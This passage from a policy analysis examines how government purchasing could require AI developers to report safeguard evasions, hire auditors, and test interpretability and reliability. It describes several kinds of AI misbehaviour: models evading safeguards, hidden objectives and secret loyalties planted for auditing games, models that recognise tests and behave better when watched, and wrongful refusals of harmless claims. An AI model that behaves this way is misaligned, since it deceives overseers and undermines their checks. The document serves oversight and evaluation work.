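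The $100 million threshold would exempt small suppliers, but how many large ones it would cover depends on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or only the money spent. If they count ceilings, all four developers with 2025 Pentagon contracts would be covered, because each contract has a $200 million ceiling. If they count only spending, a company could stay below the threshold for years.

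A $100 million contract is also small for these companies. If Anthropic earned that amount in one year, it would be about 0.15% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. But few developers would turn one down to avoid the reports, because at a 44% margin it would leave $44 million, far more than 20 compliance staff would cost. Having to share company secrets might deter developers more than the cost of staff.

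The bill could give the Pentagon information it has no other way to get. Much of what a developer learns about a model comes from its own training and testing, before any customer sees the model. The bill would also make concealment riskier, because an executive would have to certify the record four times a year.

However, the developer that looks hardest for bad behaviour will find the most. Suppose two companies' models each evade a safeguard 20 times in a year. One company detects 80% of these evasions and reports 16, while the other detects 10% and reports two. A Pentagon official who compares the totals will prefer the second company, which knows much less about its model. Hegseth has already counted rival developers' silence about their models' limits in their favour. The rules would work better if every company had to run the same tests and report the number of failures and the number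 of trials.

The wording also needs care, because people use AI agents to take steps that nobody spelled out. If an agent installs a missing software package while fixing a bug, one company might call that an unprompted autonomous action and another might call it good service. Without shared definitions, the Pentagon could receive hundreds of reports from one supplier and none from another whose models behave the same way.

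As proposed, the bill combines reporting duties with voluntary guidance. A company could comply by reporting evasions without fixing any of them, unless the Pentagon used the reports to decide what to buy.

The bill is not law, and there is no sign that Congress has acted on it since Vincent's article of 8 October. The annual defence act would be an obvious place to include it. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a weaker version of its guidance in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That amendment would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on insider threats, but it expressly does not require them to follow the advice.

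### Auditors without a contract

The largest developers have also promised the White House that they will let outsiders check their work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

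The AI labs are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Standards for their controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January, so the labs are due to hire the auditors before anyone has set standards for the controls they will examine.

The Accord is voluntary and is not a procurement requirement. No federal contract is known to depend on it, and a company that ignored it could still sell to every agency. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

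Outside auditors should still improve on attestations, because someone other than the seller looks at the evidence. How much they improve on them will depend on what they are free to examine and publish. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Government evaluators did the work under the Orange Book, which avoided this problem. An agency could use the Accord in its purchasing by asking every bidder for its latest audit report and giving less credit to companies that withheld it. GSA's existing contracts would be a convenient place to start.

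### When a report changes the product

A disclosure requirement can improve a product if the seller has to do useful work to answer it. For example, if a city asks how often a chatbot's answers are wrong in Spanish, a vendor that has never checked must run a test. If the test finds an error rate of 30%, the vendor will probably want to fix the problem before telling anyone. But a vendor can answer a question about its "commitment to responsible AI" without testing anything. The cities' fact sheet did ask about performance, but vendors could skip the test because the cities accepted answers without numbers.

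The vendor must also expect somebody to check its claims, which need not be expensive. If a vendor claims that its model handles 95% of benefit claims correctly when the true figure is 85%, the agency can run the model on 100 past claims and reject it if it makes ten or more mistakes. The model would pass this test only about 6% of the time, while a model that really is 95% accurate would fail about 3% of the time.

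The agency doesn't even have to check everyone. If it picks one vendor in four at random, the exaggerating vendor gets through with probability

f = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.06 ≈ 0.77

Δp is the increase in a seller's chance of winning from complying. If a compliant seller has an even chance of winning and the agency grants no waivers, Δp is 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.12. With no checks, it would be zero. Penalties for false claims would add to the incentive to comply, because a failed check gives prosecutors evidence.

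Incident reports need a different approach, since an agency can't easily reproduce a theft or an unexpected action by an AI agent. It can compare the developer's reports with those from users, auditors and former employees. It should also penalise companies for concealing a fault or failing to fix it, but not merely for reporting one.

Disclosure is least promising for interpretability. A developer could truthfully report how many interpretability researchers it employs, how many papers they publish and which tools they use, and a buyer would still not know whether they could explain a particular decision. The report would become useful if the developer had to use the model's internal workings to predict, for example, which kinds of disability claim the model will get wrong, and the agency then tested the prediction.

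## Proposals to buy interpretable and reliable AI, and whether a contract could test for them

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes the most direct proposal for buying interpretable AI. It proposes that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy highly advanced AI for high-stakes work, and suggests counting a poor understanding of a model's internal workings as part of its cost.

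The memo presents this as an interim measure. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive thought it could take five to ten years to understand models reliably, while some forecasters expected AI with human-level general ability as early as 2027. Agencies would therefore have to choose among models that nobody fully understands, though engineers might understand some better than others.

### A charge for poor understanding

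The memo gives no formula, but a simple one would be

evaluated cost = P + r·g

P is the bid price. The gap g runs from 0, for a model whose behaviour engineers can fully explain from its internal workings, to 1, for a model they cannot explain at all. The risk charge r is the dollar amount the agency adds for a gap of 1.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs receives two bids for its claims model. Bid A costs $10 million and has a gap of 0.8. Bid B costs $11.5 million, but its engineers understand their model better, so the gap is 0.3.

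| Risk charge (r) | Evaluated cost of bid A | Evaluated cost of bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.0 million | $11.5 million | A |
| $2 million | $11.6 million | $12.1 million | A |
| $3 million | $12.4 million | $12.4 million | Tie |
| $4 million | $13.2 million | $12.7 million | B |

The award changes at the difference in price divided by the difference in gap, which is $1.5 million ÷ 0.5, or $3 million.

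The department could estimate r from the cost of errors that engineers did not foresee. Suppose a model will wrongly refuse 6,000 claims over the life of the contract, and correcting each refusal afterwards costs $500 more than if engineers had known to send that kind of claim to a person. Then r is $3 million, the value at which the two bids tie. The cheaper bid wins if the extra cost is $400 a claim, and the better-understood one wins if it is $600.

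This method has an advantage over a pass mark because a seller gains from every improvement. With r at $4 million, cutting the gap by 0.1 is worth $400,000 on each bid. The method also limits what the agency will pay for understanding, so officials would not have to reject every available model.

The weak point is g, because the memo acknowledges that the preference requires a "ranking" of interpretability efforts and that defining one is currently difficult. If each score in the example could be 0.1 too high or too low, the true difference between the bids could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the risk charge at which the award changes could be anywhere from $2.1 million to $5 million. An agency that had set the charge at $4 million could not tell which bid should win. It would also have to defend its scores if the losing bidder protested.

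A buyer that ranks developers on their "efforts" could also reward indirect signs, such as how many interpretability researchers they employ, much as the Orange Book's evaluators rewarded good documentation.

An agency could also charge for the same risk twice. If it has already tested both models on past claims and accounted for their error rates, the extra charge makes sense only for failures that the tests would miss. These failures worry people most about frontier models, but they are also the hardest to price.

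### The Action Plan's item on interpretability

The federal government has so far treated interpretability as a research problem. America's AI Action Plan, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reprints the plan's three recommended actions. DARPA was to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and the next national plan for AI research was to prioritise those subjects. Several agencies were also to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security.

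None of these is a procurement requirement. Yet the same plan told the government to contract only with frontier developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias". The administration was willing to use its buying power to promote political neutrality, even though there was no agreed test for it, but did not do the same for interpretability. In its response to the plan, the Federation of American Scientists repeated its call for a purchasing preference. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, wrote that national security agencies have a crucial role in "sending a demand signal" for interpretable, controllable and robust systems.

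AI Forge, DARPA's university research programme, carries out the first action. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, so academic interest is strong. The second-round challenges listed by GovSignals include detecting an emerging failure early enough to act and establishing what caused it, and a buyer could test a supplier on both.

DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) reports on a panel where federal and industry officials said that AI must offer explainability and transparency to earn the government's trust. Jason Payne, chief technology officer of Microsoft's federal business, named explainability as one of the "key themes", though a seller can provide explainability without interpretability.

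### Paying for a product that does not exist yet

The Federation's memo also lists advance market commitments among the ways to fund interpretability. These are binding promises to buy or subsidize a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a set specification. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion commitment that several governments and the Gates Foundation made in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The donors paid only for vaccines that met a published specification, and an independent committee judged whether each one did.

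Suppose a company has a chance a of developing the product if it pays C for the research. If it succeeds, the judges accept its product with probability j. If it does no research, or its research fails, it can still submit an inadequate product, which slips through with probability f. V is the profit from an accepted product. The research is worth paying for if

a·(j − f)·V > C

For example, agencies might promise an extra $500 for each of the first 400,000 yearly licences for a model that meets an interpretability specification, a total of $200 million. A company expects to sell half of these licences. It charges $300 a licence and spends $200 serving each customer, so with the extra $500 it earns $600 a licence, and V is $120 million. The research costs $40 million and has a 40% chance of success, and the judges accept 90% of adequate products.

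If the judges never accept an inadequate product, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.9 × $120 million, or $43.2 million, and the company goes ahead. Without the top-up, V would be $20 million and the expected gain $7.2 million, so the company would not go ahead.

If the judges are easier to fool and accept 30% of inadequate products, the gain from doing the research falls to 0.4 × 0.6 × $120 million, or $28.8 million. The company then does better by skipping the research and submitting a persuasive description of an ordinary model. In this example, research stops being worthwhile once the judges accept more than about 7% of inadequate products. A larger fund would raise that limit, but it would also attract more companies that bluff.

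A committee buying vaccines can check trial results, but nobody has a comparable specification for an interpretable model, so a commitment today to buy one would probably reward the most convincing submission. Reliability would be easier to judge, although private customers already pay developers to improve it.

In a more practical variant of the memo's proposal, agencies would act as the "buyer of first resort" for interpretability platforms, the software that engineers use to examine a model. A $10 million order would matter far more to a specialist company selling such tools than to a frontier developer. An agency could also judge the tools by whether they helped its staff find faults.

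### What auditors can find inside a model

The memo suggests developing standard benchmarks for interpretability, though it notes that this may be premature. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues that tests how well different methods locate the parts of a network responsible for a known behaviour. The benchmark has produced clear results. For example, a popular way of dividing a network's activity into concepts did no better than using the raw activity. But it ranks methods for studying models, whereas an agency has to choose between models, and a high score for a vendor's method wouldn't show that the vendor understands the model it is selling.

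Auditing games come closer to what a buyer needs. Researchers train a flaw into a model, then ask auditors who don't know the flaw to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early one in 2025 with four teams. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams could search the training data for clues, so the result does not show how much analyzing the model's internal workings helped.

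*AuditBench* (2026) makes such exercises repeatable. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate the models and gave it different tools to see which helped most.

Tools that examined the models' internal workings sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that worked from outside, especially those that used a second model to write varied prompts for the suspect model. Some tools that performed well alone did not help the agent at all. These results are a problem for proposals to require interpretability, because an agency that mainly wants to find hidden faults might currently do better by paying for more questioning of the model.

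Auditing games address the common objection that explanations can sound plausible but be false. The organisers plant a flaw in the model, so they know whether the auditors' explanation of its behaviour is right. In DARPA's earlier user studies, researchers had to infer an explanation's value from how people performed with it.

An agency could turn this into a qualifying exam for a supplier's auditors. It might commission 40 copies of a model, plant a flaw in 20 of them, and ask the auditors which copies are faulty. Without the clean copies, a team that always reported a fault would get full marks. A team that guessed at random would classify 27 or more copies correctly only about 2% of the time.

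Passing the exam would be evidence of skill at finding planted flaws, which may differ from natural ones. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations, says it is unclear whether results on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. An agency should therefore treat the exam as a minimum qualification and not rank models by it.

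Developers have begun to report analyses of the internal workings of the models they sell. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described looking for internal signs that the model recognised artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of those signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is useful to a buyer because it suggests that ordinary safety tests made the model look a little better behaved than it was. Questioning the model would probably have revealed this less clearly.

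But Anthropic chose what to examine and what to publish, and an agency without access to the weights could not repeat the analysis. A contract could require a similar analysis of every new version and let the agency choose some of the questions. The veterans' department might ask whether the model represents a claimant's race internally when it assesses a claim, even if the form does not mention race.

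Sceptics doubt that interpretability methods will keep up with the models. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, whom the Federation's memo cites, argue that large networks may be too complex to compress into explanations that a person can follow. DARPA also acknowledges that current methods do not scale. If the sceptics are right, a requirement to understand a whole frontier model would exclude every bidder. Bidders might still be able to meet a much narrower requirement, such as predicting how the model will behave on one kind of benefit claim.

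### Right once and right every time

Reliability is far easier to test than interpretability. The basic method is to ask a model each question several times and count the questions it answers correctly every time. If it has a chance p of being right on each independent try, its chance of being right on all k tries is pᵏ. At 97% accuracy, that chance is 89% for four tries and 61% for sixteen. The same calculation applied to the thousands of circuits in the Apollo computer.

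Google researchers applied this idea to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). They collected 544 short problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The problems come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original without help. The researchers ran every problem six times on 18 models.

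The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The main consistency score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four problems in a family four times. The five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If their errors had been spread at random, the average would have been about 60%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in particular problems, which helps a buyer who can find out what those problems have in common. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

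Models that score similarly on an ordinary test can have very different consistency scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on consistency. Some of that difference came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. An agency would probably want to count them too, because a claims model that refuses to process a harmless claim has not done its job.

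The researchers kept only problems that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed to solve, so these figures do not give error rates for ordinary work. They also do not show that people are more reliable. On the original problems that remained in the test, individual people were right 91% of the time, below the best models' single-try accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the same person would get every variant right. A department deciding whether to replace a manual process should give its own staff the same test before it sets a pass mark for the AI system.

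Settings matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following problems fell from 97.5% to 55%, while its score on visual problems hardly changed. A seller could demonstrate a model at high effort and then run it at low effort to save money, so the contract should specify the reasoning effort or apply the test to the service as delivered.

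Reliability also seems to be improving without a federal requirement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on a consistency benchmark, and version 5.2 scored 74%. The benchmark was not yet public when Anthropic trained either version. Ordinary commercial demand is a likely cause, although better general ability would also raise the score.

### Testing agents that act

A claims assistant that looks up records and updates files can fail in more ways than a model that answers a question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, one with 165 research tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

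Over 24 months of model releases, the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but they did not consistently get better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong, which a supervisor needs to know to decide what to check.

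The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and developers have since released several generations. The study's finding of slow progress may already be out of date, though its methods should stay useful for longer. Its two benchmarks also cover only a small sample of the work agents do.

One of the study's twelve measures shows why an agency cannot simply copy a metric into a contract. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, the measure of consistent outcomes is

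(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It is also 1 if the agent always fails, as when a model wrongly refuses the same veteran on every run. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of accuracy, so a contract has to require accuracy as well.

One proposal is that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a trial, with stricter requirements for agents that have more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a caseworker who checks all its work, but it should not send out decisions alone.

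A stricter reliability standard requires more tests. If a model assesses 299 randomly chosen claims without a serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the model's rate of serious errors is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 claims without a serious error. The agency may have that many old claims, but its staff have probably not carefully checked the correct answer for that many.

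Sellers may also train their models to pass the tests. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their problems and kept the rest private. Hidden questions help, as OMB recognises in its memo on buying AI, but DARPA warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test environment and behave differently in it. An agency can reduce these risks by writing new variants for each round of tests and mixing some checked cases into the live workload, where neither the seller nor the model can easily identify them.

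### Contract rules in Europe, Britain and Canada

Other governments have put some of these ideas into their purchasing rules. The European Union has model clauses for buying AI, which a public authority can choose to add to a contract. A group of public buyers updated them in March 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments and so affects what they ask of suppliers.

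| Rules | Understanding | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Supplier helps explain individual decisions | Buyer and supplier record accuracy levels in an annex, and buyer can audit |
| JSP 936 | People responsible for a system must understand it well enough for their role | Defence teams must gather evidence of reliability, robustness and safety throughout the system's life |
| Canada's directive | Department must give people a meaningful explanation of decisions | Department tests before launch and keeps the right to access and test proprietary software |

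The European clause on explanations is the most useful for a buyer who wants to check them. It requires the supplier to identify the main factors behind a decision and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. If the supplier says that a second medical report would have reversed a refusal, an official can test this by adding one to the file and running the model again. A series of wrong predictions shows that the supplier's explanations are false, though a correct prediction does not prove that the supplier understands the network.

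The British directive fits military work better because it concerns the people who use and command a system as well as those affected by it. An operator needs to know when to distrust a target alert, and an engineer needs to know why the alert was wrong. But "well enough" has to be judged for each project, so a supplier cannot tell from the directive alone what it must build.

Canada's right of access would let an agency audit a model even if the supplier wanted to keep it closed, but a small customer may not be able to get that right from a frontier developer.

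None of the three sets a general minimum standard for reliability or requires interpretability in the strict sense. That is sensible for rules that cover everything from translation to weapons, but it leaves each buyer to set its own thresholds. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. An authority starts with a principle such as transparency, turns it into a specific requirement, and writes that into the tender as a minimum condition, a way of scoring bids or a test before acceptance. For explanations, it should specify which behaviour the supplier must explain, to whom and when.

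Suppose a city wants a transparent model for housing applications. It could require the supplier to give a caseworker the main reasons for each recommendation within ten seconds. Before accepting the system, the city would have caseworkers use those reasons to predict the result for 50 altered applications. Abbasi and colleagues have not tried their method on a real purchase, so it is unclear whether busy officials would use it. Suppliers would still learn much more about what to build from such requirements than from the word "transparent".

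### Specifying the result or the method

All these rules mix two kinds of requirement. Outcome requirements specify what the system must achieve, such as 95% agreement with experienced staff on hidden claims. Method requirements specify how the supplier must work, for example by examining the model's internal workings before each release.

Outcome requirements leave suppliers free to find the cheapest solution, and they are harder to satisfy with documents alone. American guidance favours them for civilian purchases. They work badly for rare disasters because no agency can run enough tests. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not establish that rate, so regulators also examine how manufacturers design and check an aircraft. Buyers of AI for weapons or power grids have a similar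 reason to look beyond test scores.

Requirements to use a particular method can go out of date quickly. In 2024 an agency might reasonably have required developers to use sparse autoencoders, then a very popular tool for finding concepts inside a network. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that the tool had done worse than simpler techniques on a practical task, and gave it a lower priority. A three-year contract signed in 2024 could have obliged suppliers to keep using it even as leading researchers moved away from it.

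In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of them staff of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, propose a compromise. A programme must explicitly claim that its system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, support the claim with evidence, and plan how to keep that evidence current as the system changes. Developers must assess the risks but can choose the technique. The paper treats explainability as one way of controlling certain risks, so a team would need it where it prevented a particular kind of accident. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the programme's argument is good.

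Interpretability looks like a method, but an agency could buy it as an outcome by paying for correct predictions. *Would this change your answer?* uses a suitable comparison, which measures a tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with it than without it. The veterans' department could choose 200 unseen claims and ask two teams which ones the model will get wrong. One team can examine the model's internal workings, and the other can only study its past answers. If the first team is right on 74% of the claims and the second on 62%, the standard error of the difference is

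√[(0.74 × 0.26 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 200] ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The 12-point advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck.

That would give the department a defensible value for the memo's gap g, at least for this one job. The department could set g at the share of claims the first team got wrong, and charge each bidder accordingly. It would have to keep the claims secret until the teams had handed over their tools, so that a supplier couldn't run the model on them in advance. If the team without internal access did just as well, as *AuditBench* suggests it might, the department should pay for the outside analysis and not insist on interpretability.

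The test still depends on one requirement about method, which is that auditors have access to the model. A developer could meet it without handing over its weights by letting cleared auditors work on its premises, as some laboratories already do with outside evaluators, and sending only the predictions to the department.
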